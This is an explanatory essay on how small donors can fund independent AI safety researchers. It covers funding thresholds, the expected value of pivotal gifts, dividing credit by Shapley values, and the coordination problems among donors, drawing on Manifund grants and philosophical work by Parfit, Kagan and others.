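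Even where any sum helps, the last $1,000 may do much less than the first. *Our grantmaking process*, by ARM Fund, which supports work on reducing AI risk, warns that successful projects often struggle to use extra money as effectively as they used their earlier funding. A donor who offers money for computing should therefore ask which experiment the researcher would drop without it.

### What happened when researchers got the money

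Manifund's fundraising appeal presents the grants to Rob Long, Joseph Bloom and Neuronpedia as successes. For each of these hand-picked cases, the original proposals and payment records show what the researcher was doing before the grant and how much money other people gave.

In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Long asked for five weeks' salary. The regrantor Joel Becker estimated that Long spent about 20 hours a week on interviews, job hunting and funding applications, and offered to pay for those hours so that Long could spend them on research. That came to 100 hours over five weeks, which Becker raised to 120 to allow for expenses and underestimation. At $60 an hour, he gave $7,200 in October 2023. He doubted that Long needed the money, but thought that "people should be paid for important work".

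Five other gifts brought the total to $12,020. Long withdrew $10,000, and the remaining $2,020 was still in the account about three years later, so the last of those gifts can't have paid for the five weeks. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch" and finished a paper on using AI systems' self-reports to assess their moral status. The paper was already under way when Becker made the grant, which suggests the money gave Long more time for it rather than making it possible.

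Bloom's case is closer to that of the researcher who needs $30,000. In its appeal, Manifund credits a $25,000 grant in July 2023 with six months of his work, but his account on the platform lists two gifts of $25,000 and six small ones, or $51,400 in total. Either the six months cost about twice as much as the appeal implies, or the money lasted longer than six months.

Bloom had already been doing independent research for six months when the grant arrived. In a progress report on Manifund, he wrote that he couldn't claim his early results had done much for alignment or interpretability. He asked his two main donors whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, and they agreed. He then released a set of them for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and the code to train more. He later turned this work into SAE Lens, a software library that other interpretability researchers use.

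It is hard to tell how much of this depended on the donors. By the time of the report, Bloom had secured another six months of funding from a different grant programme. He was also taking part in MATS without accepting its money, so the donors may have saved MATS some money.

Neuronpedia's $2,500 gift, also from July 2023, was its first outside funding, according to the appeal. But Lin had already built a working website, and Austin Chen of Manifund meant the gift as a reward for that. Chen estimated that three or four weeks of comparable software work would cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. The gift came too late to cause that work, though it may have encouraged Lin to continue. Soon afterwards, another funder approved a $25,000 grant.

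By February 2024 Lin had spent all his grants and was paying for the site himself, while working more than 70 hours a week. The LTFF later funded the site, and Manifund reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools. Unlike many researchers, Lin, a former Apple engineer, could keep working for a while without a grant.

None of these three clearly left a job because a grant reached some threshold, and the clearest example of a threshold comes from someone who gave up. Long moved hours from one kind of work to another, Bloom was already independent, and Lin had built the site before anyone paid him.

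*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes Richard Möhn's four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. He lived in southern Japan and supported himself with part-time work. In December 2018 he left his job when Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, agreed to fund him. He received nine months of funding, spread over about a year, or about $45,000 at the $5,000 a month he had settled on. He wrote software, studied machine learning for the third time and ran experiments, and then two funds turned him down.

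AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, had accepted Möhn for spring 2020 and chosen his proposal for one of its teams. He couldn't find the money to support himself from March to May, and in March he left the field. At his usual rate, those three months would have cost $15,000.

A $15,000 gift might have got Möhn through the camp, but it may not have made him a successful researcher. He thought his biggest mistake was trying to produce results before he knew enough machine learning. He also blamed jumping between projects and not knowing people who could vouch for him. Steadier funding would have helped most with the first problem, since he had to relearn the basics after each long break. Möhn remained useful to the field, and coordinated applications for a later AI Safety Camp.

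### Is there really a threshold?

Many researchers manage with less than the full sum. The simplest way is to use savings. Someone who needs $30,000 and will spend $8,000 of their own has to raise only $22,000. Others work part-time. Before its first outside grants, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that Manifund also funded, had two part-time staff and a budget of $35,000 a year. The grants let its founder do less paid consulting.

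Researchers can also combine money from several sources. The LTFF's nine borderline cases include a doctoral student with some funding from elsewhere, and the AI governance book had other funders for its earlier sections. Lucy Farnik, a doctoral student in interpretability, asked for a salary on Manifund and received only $1,590, a small supplement to her other support. She spent all of it on salary and continued the research, partly through MATS.

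So there is good reason to doubt that every researcher has a fixed sum below which a gift changes nothing. But the researchers who manage without such a sum are not typical. They have savings, a university place, a flexible job or few dependants. The threshold matters most for researchers without these advantages, and many of them never start, so they leave no progress reports. Looking only at funded projects will therefore make thresholds seem less strict than they are.

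Working with less money can also make the research worse. Someone who does paid work three days a week has less time to think and may take more than twice as long to finish. Möhn worked part-time for much of his four years and regretted not studying properly first.

Most people probably have more than one threshold. Suppose the researcher in the $30,000 example would take three months of unpaid leave if they had $15,000, and the full six months if they had $30,000. With less than $15,000, they would stay in the job and work on the project at weekends. If other people have already offered $12,000, funding the six-month plan would take another $18,000, but funding the three-month plan would take only $3,000. Three donors giving $1,000 each could then change what the researcher does.

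Funders can build steps into a grant too. Under Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), the nonprofit may pay for longer or more expensive work in instalments, each due when the researcher reaches a milestone. This limits the funder's losses if the work goes badly. It does less to reduce the amount needed to get someone to leave a job, because they may not resign for the first $15,000 unless they think they'll probably get the second.

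### Asking "What would you do with half?"

A donor can find these steps most easily by asking what the researcher would do with half the money. Some applicants volunteer this information. According to Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, the researcher Gavin Leech requested $8,000 for a basic version of a 2024 survey of AI safety research and $17,000 for a fuller one. Two regrantors gave $9,000, enough for the basic version. Open Philanthropy then added $5,000 and other donors $12,000.

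Leech received $26,000, more than the price of the fuller version, but never made the polished report for policymakers that was supposed to come with it. Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund the report, and the spare money went towards the 2025 survey, though donors who gave after the first $9,000 may have thought they were paying only for the fuller version. A late donor should ask what the next $1,000 will buy, as well as what the whole budget is for.

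The researcher's answer to the question about half will usually be one of these:

- *"I'd work for three months instead of six."* There is a lower step, and the donor can ask what the researcher would finish by then.
- *"I'd do it part-time."* The threshold depends on the researcher's other income. The donor should ask how many hours a week that leaves.
- *"I'd use smaller models or run fewer experiments."* The researcher's time is probably already paid for, and a small gift can help straight away.
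- *"I'd stay in my job."* The threshold is real, and the donor should ask who else might supply the rest.
- *"I'd do the same work anyway."* There is no threshold for the gift to help reach.

Researchers have reasons to distort their answers. Someone who hopes for the full $30,000 may insist that half is useless, while someone worried about losing a $1,000 gift may say that every dollar helps. The donor can reduce this problem by asking before saying how much they might give, and by requesting a short plan and budget for each of two or three sums. Asking what the researcher did the last time money ran short also helps. When it did, Lin paid Neuronpedia's bills himself, and Möhn left the field.

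It also helps to ask about dates. A researcher whose employer needs three months' notice can't use a bridge grant next week, and one whose lease ends in June may have to decide by May. If the researcher could start on $15,000, the donor should ask what happens after three months, because someone who can't return to their old job may need the whole $30,000.

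## What is a gift worth if it covers only part of the sum?

Take the researcher who won't leave their job for less than $30,000, and a donor who gives $1,000 without knowing how much others will give. The gift is *pivotal* if the total reaches $30,000 with it but not without it.

### The chance that a gift is pivotal

Let *T* be the threshold, *d* the gift, *S* the total from everyone else and *V* the value of the research. The gift is pivotal only if *S* is less than *T* and *S* + *d* is at least *T*, so:

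expected value of the gift = V × P(T − d ≤ S < T)

Here *P* means "the probability that". A $1,000 gift makes the difference only if the others give at least $29,000 but less than $30,000. At 10 units per dollar, as in the earlier examples, the six months are worth 300,000 units. The formula assumes nobody else changes their gift in response, so it leaves out displacement.

The $1,000 is worth nothing if nobody else gives, or if the others have already given $30,000. If the others' total is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $60,000, the gift has a 1 in 60 chance of being pivotal and is worth 5,000 units on average.

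Under the same assumption, a $30,000 gift has a 1 in 2 chance of being pivotal, because it is pivotal whenever the others give less than $30,000. It is therefore worth 150,000 units, thirty times as much as the $1,000 gift. Both gifts are worth 5 units per dollar rather than 10, because half the time the others would have paid for everything.

So in this case the small gift is worth its proportional share of the large one. With other odds it can be worth much less or much more:

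| What the others will give | Chance that $1,000 is pivotal | Chance that $30,000 is pivotal | Small gift compared with its proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from $0 to $60,000, equally likely | 1 in 60 | 1 in 2 | Equal |
| 50% chance of the full $30,000, 40% chance of nothing, 10% chance of something in between | 1 in 300 | 1 in 2 | A fifth |
| $27,000 already, plus anything from $0 to $5,000 more | 1 in 5 | 3 in 5 | Ten times |

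The middle row is probably the most realistic for someone who has applied to a large fund and told few other people. Whether or not the fund pays, a $1,000 gift is unlikely to matter. In the bottom row, a $3,000 gift would do as much as a $30,000 gift, so a small donor can achieve a lot by giving to a campaign that has nearly reached its goal.

### What happens to money that falls short

The calculation so far assumes that the researcher keeps the money whatever happens, and that the money does no good if they stay in their job. A donor who could give to another project at 8 units per dollar, with no threshold, would do better to give there, because a certain 8,000 units is more than an average of 5,000.

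Now suppose that all donors get their money back if the total falls short, and spend it elsewhere, where each dollar does 8 units of good. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the other donors' total is a multiple of $1,000 from $0 to $59,000, with each amount equally likely. In 29 of these 60 cases, the total falls short and the donor's $1,000 does 8,000 units of good elsewhere.

Refunds make the gift more valuable when the total falls short, but less valuable when the gift is pivotal. Without a pivotal gift, the other donors would have got back $29,000 and done 232,000 units of good elsewhere, so the gift adds only 68,000 units. The average is (29 × 8,000 + 68,000) / 60, which is 5,000 units again. The exact match depends on the equal chances, but whatever the odds, supplying the last $1,000 matters less with refunds because the other donors would otherwise get their money back.

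If the campaign also stops accepting money once it reaches $30,000, the donor keeps the $1,000 in the remaining 30 cases too. The average then rises to 9,000 units, and offering the money to the researcher is better than giving it elsewhere.

The researcher might instead do less work if the gifts total less. Suppose $15,000 pays for three months of work, worth 100,000 units, and a second $15,000 adds another 200,000. The gift can now be pivotal at either step. If the chance is 1 in 60 at each, the gift is still worth (100,000 + 200,000) / 60, or 5,000 units. The lower step helps most when the donor knows roughly where the total will end up. If the others are equally likely to give $12,000, $13,000, $14,000, $15,000 or $16,000, a $1,000 gift has a 1 in 5 chance of paying for the three months, so it is worth 20,000 units. It would be worth nothing if the researcher insisted on $30,000.

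### Do small chances add up?

Philosophers have long argued about how to value a small chance of making a large difference, mostly using examples about voting and shopping. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) wrote that he thought it was a mistake to ignore such chances when the stakes are high. He used an estimate that one vote in a large, closely fought state had a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a US presidential election. There were about two hundred million Americans, so the expected benefit of a vote was twice the average benefit per person of electing the better candidate. Voting was worthwhile if that average benefit was more than half of what the voter gave up by voting.

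In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) applied similar reasoning to buying chicken, in defense of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Critics had pointed out that one purchase seems to make no difference to how many chickens farms raise. Kagan imagined a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of leading to an order for 25 chickens, so on average each purchase causes one chicken to suffer. The average is the same for any batch size, because the chance of triggering an order falls in proportion to the size of the order.

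Kagan added that a customer's effect depends on the day's total, not on their place in the queue. If 67 people each buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates and would have done so without any one of them. If 150 people do, the butcher orders six crates, but would have ordered only five if any one of them had stayed at home.

A fund that makes another $30,000 grant each time it collects $30,000 works like the butcher. A $1,000 gift to it has about a 1 in 30 chance of leading to a whole extra grant. But a single researcher has only one threshold, and the total given may be far from it.

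Mark Budolfson (2018) made a similar objection in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. He imagined a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Sales never come close to 18,000, so the chance that one purchase triggers the larger print run is far smaller than the 1 in 5,000 that Kagan's reasoning implies. At 1 in 5,000, each purchase would cause one more shirt to be printed on average. Budolfson argued that real supply chains also contain buffers, such as unsold meat that is made into dog food, so one purchase has almost no expected effect on production.

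The same thing can happen with donors. Suppose 59 other people are each thinking of giving the researcher $1,000 and decide independently. If each has a 50% chance of giving, the expected total is $29,500, and one more donor has about a 1 in 10 chance of being pivotal. If each has a 25% chance, the expected total is $14,750 and the chance of being pivotal falls to about 1 in 27,000, which makes the gift worth about 11 units.

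Brian Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replied that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them. To conclude that a purchase has almost no expected effect, a shopper would need to know roughly where the thresholds are and how much other people will buy. Budolfson supplied these facts in the T-shirt example, but Hedden thought that not even industry experts know them for chicken. In the donor example, if the donor has no idea how likely the other 59 are to give and treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the chance of being pivotal returns to exactly 1 in 60.

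Donors often know more than shoppers do. Hedden accepted that voters can use polls to judge whether an election will be close. A donor on Manifund can similarly see the researcher's minimum and the offers so far. If the offers total $2,000 two days before the deadline, Budolfson is right that another $1,000 will almost certainly change nothing. If they total $29,200, the same gift is worth far more than the average. Kagan also allowed that a customer who knows for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day does no harm by buying the 67th.

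*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) offers another reply to Budolfson, which is that buffers large enough to make one person's effort pointless also give the group a reason not to bother. That may be true of chicken, where it could take a huge number of people to get past the buffers. It is less convincing for the researcher, because thirty donors who each have a 1 in 27,000 chance of being pivotal could still pay for the work if they all gave.

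In a later chapter on the marginal effect of donations, Budolfson and Spears calculate the good done per dollar by multiplying three factors: how much a gift raises the charity's budget, how much more the charity does with a bigger budget, and how much good the extra activity does. If any factor is zero, the gift does no good. For an independent researcher, the first factor is zero if the gift fully displaces other funding, and the second is zero if the total stays below the threshold.

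### If every donor was needed, who gets the credit?

Suppose thirty donors give $1,000 each and the researcher does the six months of work. If any one donor had not given, the work would not have happened. Each donor can therefore truthfully say that their gift made a difference of 300,000 units, the full value of the research. But the thirty claims add up to 9 million units, thirty times that value.

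With thirty-one donors, the claims add up to zero, because any one donor could have kept their money and the researcher would still have had $30,000.

Parfit rejected the "share-of-the-total view", which would avoid both results by crediting each donor with an equal share of the total benefit. In his examples, a hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people standing on a platform are heavy enough to raise a lift and save them all. In the first example, five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people alone. If all five go to the platform, each one's share is twenty lives, which is more than ten. On the share view, the fifth person should therefore join the other four, even though four are enough and the ten other people will die.

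In the second example, only four people are available, and one of them could save fifty others elsewhere. That person's share of the mission is 25 lives, so on the share view they should leave, which would save fifty people instead of a hundred.

Parfit tried to repair the view by adjusting each share for its effect on everyone else's. In the first example, the fifth person's share is 20 lives, but by joining they reduce each of the other four shares from 25 to 20, which cancels their own share. In the second example, the fourth person has a share of 25 and makes possible three other shares of 25, for a total of 100. These answers are right, but the shares no longer add up to the number of lives saved. Each of the four rescuers now counts as saving all 100 people. Parfit didn't see this as an objection, because each does so with the help of the others. He concluded that people should simply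 choose the act that leads to the most lives saved.

Donors can make the same mistake. Suppose 29 people have paid $1,000 each and can't get it back, and a thirtieth could do 12,000 units of good by giving elsewhere. The thirtieth donor's equal share of the research is only 10,000 units, so on the share view they should give elsewhere. That would lose 300,000 units of good to gain 12,000.

Parfit answers the case of too many donors differently. In a third example, five people stand on the platform when four would be enough. None of them makes a difference alone, but together they save the miners. He argued that people should consider what their group does together, as well as the effects of their own act. But someone who believes that the group is already large enough has no moral reason to join it. So the first thirty donors may each have had good reason to give, even if a thirty-first turned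 up later, but the thirty-first did not, because that donor could see that the total had already reached $30,000.

For Parfit, it doesn't matter that the donors' claims add up to more than the result, because each donor is only trying to decide what to do. But anyone who adds the claims together will overcount the result. If Joseph Bloom needed both of his $25,000 gifts for six months of research, each donor could claim all six months, and the two claims would add up to a year of work.

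### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere (2019) proposed a way to divide credit so that the shares always add up to the total. If donors join one at a time, a donor's Shapley value is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order. With thirty donors who are all needed, the first 29 to join add nothing and the last adds 300,000 units. Each donor comes last in one-thirtieth of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 10,000 units.

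With thirty-one donors, each gets credit for about 9,700 units. The extra donor hardly changes anyone's credit, but reduces each donor's counterfactual impact from 300,000 units to zero. Sempere makes the same point with Newton and Leibniz, who independently invented calculus at about the same time. If either would have done it without the other, neither had any counterfactual impact, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. The Shapley value also gives no credit to people who never add anything, and it doesn't depend on who acted first, so nobody can gain credit by waiting to pay last.

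The results are stranger when donors give different amounts. Suppose a project needs all six of its donors, one giving $25,000 and five giving $1,000 each. Each donor comes last in a sixth of the possible orders, so each gets a sixth of the credit, or 50,000 units. That is 2 units per dollar for the large donor and 50 for each small one. Gift size doesn't affect a donor's share of the credit because the work can't happen if any one of them drops out.

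The large donor gets more credit if the small ones are easier to replace. If there are six small donors with $1,000 each and any five would be enough, the large donor's share rises to about 29% and each small donor's falls to about 12%. Sempere finds the same pattern in hiring. If an organisation has one job and three equally good applicants, it gets 75% of the credit for the work and each applicant gets about 8%.

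Sempere also thinks donors should use Shapley values to choose where to give. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and is worth 15 units, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and are worth 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15 units, which looks better than the 10 units each would have if one funded Q and the other funded R. But Q and R together are worth 20 units. The Shapley value of funding P is only 7.5 units for each donor, so donors who compare Shapley values will choose Q and R.

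This works only while both donors are still deciding. If Bob has already paid $1,000 towards P and can't get it back, Alice can add 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q. She should complete P, even though her share of P is still only 7.5 units. This case has the same structure as Parfit's second rescue, and the simple Shapley calculation fails in the same way as the share view.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that Bob's payment is now fixed, so only Alice still has a choice. With one person, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact, so it gives the right answer of 15 units, but it then adds nothing to the ordinary calculation. To work out Shapley values, Alice has to know what would happen under each combination of choices, and once she knows that, she can compare the outcomes directly.

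Shapley values are more useful for judging what people have already done. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that people who overcount or undercount their own contribution will make worse decisions. A donor comparing the records of two funds, for example, needs to know whether each has claimed full credit for projects it only helped pay for.

Even then, the answer depends on who counts as a contributor. In the example with six donors, the researcher is also essential, and counting the researcher reduces each share from a sixth to a seventh. Adding an essential fiscal sponsor reduces it to an eighth. If the $25,000 came from 25 people who gave $1,000 each, there would be thirty essential donors, and those 25 would together get five-sixths of the credit instead of the one-sixth they get when counted as one donor.

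Sempere acknowledges this problem. In an invented example, an Indian state spends $60 million on vaccination and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders. If the government counts as one body, it spends about $18 for each vaccination credited to it, and the charity spends $0.40. If the government counts as ten essential bodies, the figures are about $17 and $2.20. The charity looks more cost-effective either way, but its advantage falls from about 46 times to about 8 times.

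One way to avoid the problem is to count each dollar as a separate contributor, as Sempere does in an informal proof. The donor of $25,000 then gets five-sixths of the credit, however many donors there are. This is reasonable for dividing credit among donors, but it leaves out the researcher, who contributes six months of work and no money.

Parfit had a different solution for people like Alice and Bob. He thought that someone who has made the best choice given what others are doing should still ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and that if they could persuade the group to act differently, they should. Alice could phone Bob and agree with him to fund Q and R, but this would be much harder for thirty small donors who have never met.

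## Why don't small donors simply pool their money?

Thirty people with $1,000 each could together fund the researcher for six months. If they were friends who all liked the researcher, they could probably arrange it in an afternoon. But small donors are mostly strangers who hear about different projects and decide at different times, so each has to guess what the others will do.

### Thirty donors who can't talk to each other

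Economists would call the research a *threshold public good*. It doesn't happen if the researcher raises less than $30,000, but once that amount is raised, every donor who wants the work done benefits, whether or not they gave. Suppose each of the thirty donors can give $1,000 or nothing, and the researcher keeps the money even if the total falls short. As before, the research is worth 300,000 units of good, and $1,000 given elsewhere does 8,000 units.

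Two outcomes are stable, meaning that no donor could do better by changing only their own decision:

- **Everyone gives.** A donor who dropped out would gain 8,000 units elsewhere and lose the whole 300,000.
- **Nobody gives.** A donor who gave alone would lose 8,000 units, and the researcher would stay in the job.

Any number of donors between zero and 30 is unstable. If 12 people give, each of them would do better to give elsewhere, but if 29 give, a 30th should join them.

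All thirty would prefer the first outcome, because their money would do only 240,000 units of good if they each gave it elsewhere. But a donor who expects the others to stay out is right to stay out too, so if all thirty expect this, they all stay out. Surprisingly little doubt about the others is enough to lead to this result. The table shows what a $1,000 gift is worth on average if the other 29 decide independently.

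| Chance that each other donor gives | Chance that all 29 give | Average value of the gift |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.15% | 460 units |
| 88% | 2.5% | 7,400 units |
| 90% | 4.7% | 14,100 units |
| 95% | 23% | 67,800 units |
| 99% | 75% | 224,000 units |

A donor who thinks each of the others is 88% likely to give should still take the 8,000 units elsewhere.

Having more donors than necessary makes success more likely, but the donors then have to settle who gives. If forty people are willing and only thirty are needed, there are about 848 million ways to choose the thirty. Each of the other ten can do another 8,000 units of good elsewhere, so every donor has a reason to hope to be one of the ten.

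In the standard analysis, *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), Bagnoli and Lipman imagined neighbours paying for a streetlight. They noted that people may not contribute if they could lose their money when the total falls short, so in their example the collector refunds everyone if that happens. With refunds, the neighbours may offer exactly the cost of the light, and nobody would pay more than it is worth to them. But they may still offer so little that no one person would be willing to make up the difference.

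Bagnoli and Lipman argued that the second kind is fragile. Suppose a light costs $1,000 and is worth $600 to each of two neighbours. Neither would sensibly offer more than $600, so an offer below $400 can never be enough to buy the light. If failed offers are refunded, each neighbour loses nothing by offering a little more than $400, and might get a light. When Bagnoli and Lipman assumed that nobody would make, even by mistake, an offer that could never be their best choice, only efficient outcomes remained.

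This encouraging result assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which the authors called a very strong assumption. They thought a little uncertainty would do little harm, but thirty strangers have a lot of it, since a donor usually doesn't know how many others are considering the researcher, let alone how much they would pay. So although refunds, the basis of assurance contracts, remove the risk of wasting money, donors still don't know whether to expect success.

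Lower thresholds can also make cooperation harder. In another of the paper's examples, one streetlight costs $1 and two cost $2.30. Each of two neighbours values the first light at $1 and the second at $0.70. They should buy both, but one of them must then pay at least $1.15. That person could pay $1 less, still get the first light and lose only $0.70 of benefit. A researcher who offers both a three-month plan and a six-month plan may likewise find that donors settle for three months. Bagnoli and Lipman's solution was to collect money in rounds, so that donors pay for the first step before anyone asks them about the second.

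### Why donors wait

Real donors can often see how much a campaign has raised, so they can wait to find out whether it will succeed without them. This is the giver's dilemma again, with many small donors instead of two large ones.

A small poll suggests that some donors hold off giving in case a fundraiser reaches its goal without them. According to *Solving donation coordination problems*, a forum discussion from 2015, 29 people answered a question about whether they had done this during a fundraiser for Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Fourteen (48%) said it was a reason they had held off, including one who said it was the main reason. The other 15 said it had not affected their decision.

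The poll is weak evidence. The respondents chose to answer, and none of them reported having donated, so it can't show how many people gave without waiting. A second poll in the same discussion offered more options and got 13 answers. Twelve respondents said they hadn't given mainly because they weren't convinced the organisation was the best use of the money, and nobody chose displacement as the main reason. Waiting probably influenced a fair number of donors, but few seem to have decided for that reason alone.

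Larger donors also wait for one another to give. In 2023, a week after announcing its regrantor programme, Manifund had committed about $70,000 across six large grants and wanted to move faster. It guessed that the delay arose because regrantors were busy, writing up grants took a while, and there was some "funder chicken", in which each regrantor waited for another to pay. Manifund had no measurements of how much each cause contributed. But one regrantor took funder chicken seriously enough to make small grants early as a sign of interest, according to *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*.

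Waiting takes time away from whoever is raising the money. Giving What We Can's staff estimated that it might take an extra month of staff time, and one commenter thought this understated the problem, because fundraising takes up the most creative hours of an organisation's leaders. An independent researcher has no staff to do the fundraising, and $30,000 pays for six months, so a month spent chasing donors takes up a sixth of that time.

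Waiting may also gain the donors very little. If Alice waits and Bob funds the researcher, the spare money goes to her second choice instead of his. If she values hers at 8 units per dollar and his at 7, she gains 1,000 units on a $1,000 gift. But if all thirty donors wait and the researcher loses a month of work, the loss is about 50,000 units, more than all thirty could gain by waiting. Someone in the forum discussion argued similarly that donors who think other people's judgement is nearly as good as their own should give as soon as they find a good project.

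Another commenter suggested rolling a die and giving only if a certain number comes up, with the odds set so that fundraisers fill on time. This would stop people waiting, but it doesn't work well for a single threshold. If sixty donors each toss a coin to decide whether to give $1,000, the total averages $30,000 but falls short of that 45% of the time.

### Thirty people check the same researcher

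Before giving, a careful donor might read the proposal, look at earlier work, write to a reference and talk to the researcher. If this takes five hours, thirty donors giving a total of $30,000 spend 150 hours. At $60 an hour, the rate Joel Becker used for Rob Long's grant, their time is worth $9,000. If only one in three people who look into the researcher decides to give, ninety people have to look, and their time is worth $27,000, nearly as much as the research costs.

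This takes up the researcher's time as well. Spending half an hour with each of ninety donors takes 45 hours, while a single application to a fund takes about a day.

Some duplication is useful. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, Kat Woods of Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, argues that evaluations are noisy and that even the best funders make mistakes. If donors' errors are independent, averaging four opinions halves the typical error. Halving it again takes sixteen opinions in total, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

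The donors would spend much less time if three of them each spent five hours checking and published their notes, and the other 27 each spent half an hour reading them. That takes 28.5 hours in total, or about $1,700 of effort. But a careful check is itself a public good, since everyone benefits from one person's work. Each donor would rather read someone else's notes than do the check, and readers need some reason to trust whoever wrote the notes.

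Donors with more money can get professional help. Commenters on the forum post *Is EA prepared for an influx of new, medium-sized donors?* (2025) pointed to services such as Longview. Someone giving $1,000 a year is unlikely to get that kind of help.

### Private applications and public requests

Donors can't pool their money for a researcher most of them haven't heard of. Most grant applications and rejections are private. Nonlinear spoke to dozens of people who earn money to give it away, and they often said they wanted to fund good AI safety projects but didn't know where to find them. Applicants also had trouble finding funders, and some gave up after the one or two they knew of said no.

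Even donors who see the same list may spread their money badly. *Philanthropic coordination* gives the example of two donors with $10,000 each and two charities that can each use $10,000. If the donors choose at random, there is a 50% chance that both choose the same charity, which then has more than it can use while the other has nothing. With more donors, an even split becomes less likely. If thirty people with $1,000 each choose at random between two researchers who each need $15,000 to start, there is only a 14% chance that both can start.

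One solution is for researchers to publish their requests, as they do on Manifund, but proposals take time to write and making them public can have other drawbacks. When Manifund announced its regrants, a commenter pointed out that a future employer might find an applicant's proposal, and any criticism of it, by searching for their name. This matters much more for applicants with rare names than for those with common ones.

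Public discussion can also become personal. Manifund's newsletter once praised an applicant's "stellar track record", and a reader replied that her published work seemed typical. The applicant took it well and said that donors should be able to question such praise. Other researchers might reasonably prefer to apply in private, especially if they expect to be turned down.

Tax rules also divide donors by country. Giving What We Can had a separate Canadian entity so that Canadians could get tax relief on gifts made through its platform. The organization later decided to wind the entity down, hand it over or make it dormant, to concentrate on other work.

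Losing tax relief can be enough to make a pool fail. Suppose each of the thirty donors can afford to give up $780 after tax. With relief at 22%, that pays for a gift of $1,000. If ten of them live in countries where the researcher's fiscal sponsor has no charitable status, those ten can give only $780 each. The pool then raises $27,800 instead of $30,000, which is too little for the researcher to leave the job. A sponsor in each country would solve this, but each one adds fees and paperwork to a fairly small grant.

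### When donors want different things

Thirty donors may also disagree about which research is worth funding. If twelve prefer interpretability, ten prefer policy and eight prefer theory, the groups have $12,000, $10,000 and $8,000, and no group can fund six months of anyone's work. They could all support one researcher this year and another the next, but then at least eighteen of them would first have to fund work they value less and trust the others to support their preferred work later.

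Researchers have studied mathematically how to combine gifts from people with different preferences. In *Coordinating Charitable Donations*, Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2023) propose a rule under which each donor's money goes only to charities that donor supports. In their first example, one donor has $900 and likes charities A, B and C, and another has $100 and likes C and D. The table compares three ways of dividing the $1,000.

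| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each donor splits their money equally | $300 | $300 | $350 | $50 |
| A central body divides everything equally | $250 | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| The rule of Brandt and colleagues | $300 | $300 | $300 | $100 |

If each donor splits their own gift, the second donor wastes some money on C, which already has plenty. If they divide all the money equally, $150 of the first donor's money goes to D, which that donor doesn't support. Under the rule, the second donor gives the whole $100 to D.

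The rule assumes that donors care about whichever of their chosen charities has the least money, after adjusting for how much they value each one. It then divides the money so that every donor gives only to the charities furthest behind by that donor's own standard. Brandt and colleagues prove that exactly one such division always exists. No group of donors can move its own money without leaving at least one member worse off, and nobody can do better by lying about their preferences.

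Donors may not need anyone to run the rule. Suppose they each set aside a sum every month, look at what the charities have received so far, and give wherever they think their money will help most. Brandt and colleagues show that each charity's share of the money gradually approaches the division the rule would produce. This only requires charities to publish what they receive.

The rule is a poor fit for independent researchers, though, because it assumes that donors have already set their money aside and that every charity can use any amount. If thirty donors have $30,000 in total and like two researchers equally, and each researcher needs $30,000, the rule sends $15,000 to each and neither can start. These donors should fund one researcher fully and leave the other with nothing, but the rule's idea of fairness excludes that kind of result. The rule would work better for costs with no threshold,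 such as computing for several researchers already at work.

An older model assumes instead that donors care about the total going to charities they like, not how evenly it is spread. In the example above, all $1,000 then goes to C, the only charity both donors support. This concentrates the money, which helps reach a threshold. But Brandt and colleagues note that no rule in this model can avoid waste, remove every incentive to lie, and ensure that each donor likes at least one charity that gets money. Donors who want a particular researcher funded might then pretend to like nobody else.

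### Showing donors each other's plans

Since the mid-2010s, several people have tried to build tools that let donors see what others are doing. Dawn Drescher proposed an early design in *Concept for donor coordination* (2016). Drescher wanted donors to take more risks by thinking of their gifts as part of a joint effort. One person with $1,000 may avoid a project with a one in ten chance of success, but a hundred donors who fund many such projects can expect some to work.

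In a related article, *Even More Reasons for Donor Coordination*, Drescher suggested that donors with similar aims should treat a gift as going to a whole field of work. If the organisations in that field have enough combined room for more funding, it doesn't much matter which one a donor funds, because other donors can fill the remaining gaps. The organisations would have to report honestly how much they could use, and Drescher thought a Facebook group might be enough to start with. Peter Hurford, another donor, had already opened a Slack channel for the purpose.

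This was only a design, so it directed no money. Drescher acknowledged that nobody had agreed on what "room for more funding" meant. Founders tend to think well of their own projects and may overstate how much money they can use.

The most successful attempt began after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, when many AI safety projects lost money that its founders' grant programme had promised them. Nonlinear set up a fund to help people until larger funders could step in. With the applicants' consent, it put applications into a shared database and invited about thirty other donors to review and discuss them on Slack. Some donors preferred to let Nonlinear decide, while others investigated projects themselves. Together they gave roughly $500,000.

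Nonlinear thought that sharing the applications might have led to four times as many people getting funded and ten times as much in donations. These are its own guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The circumstances were also unusual. Donors knew that good projects had just lost their funding, so they had less reason to suspect that everyone else had turned those projects down. The need was also urgent, which made waiting harder to justify.

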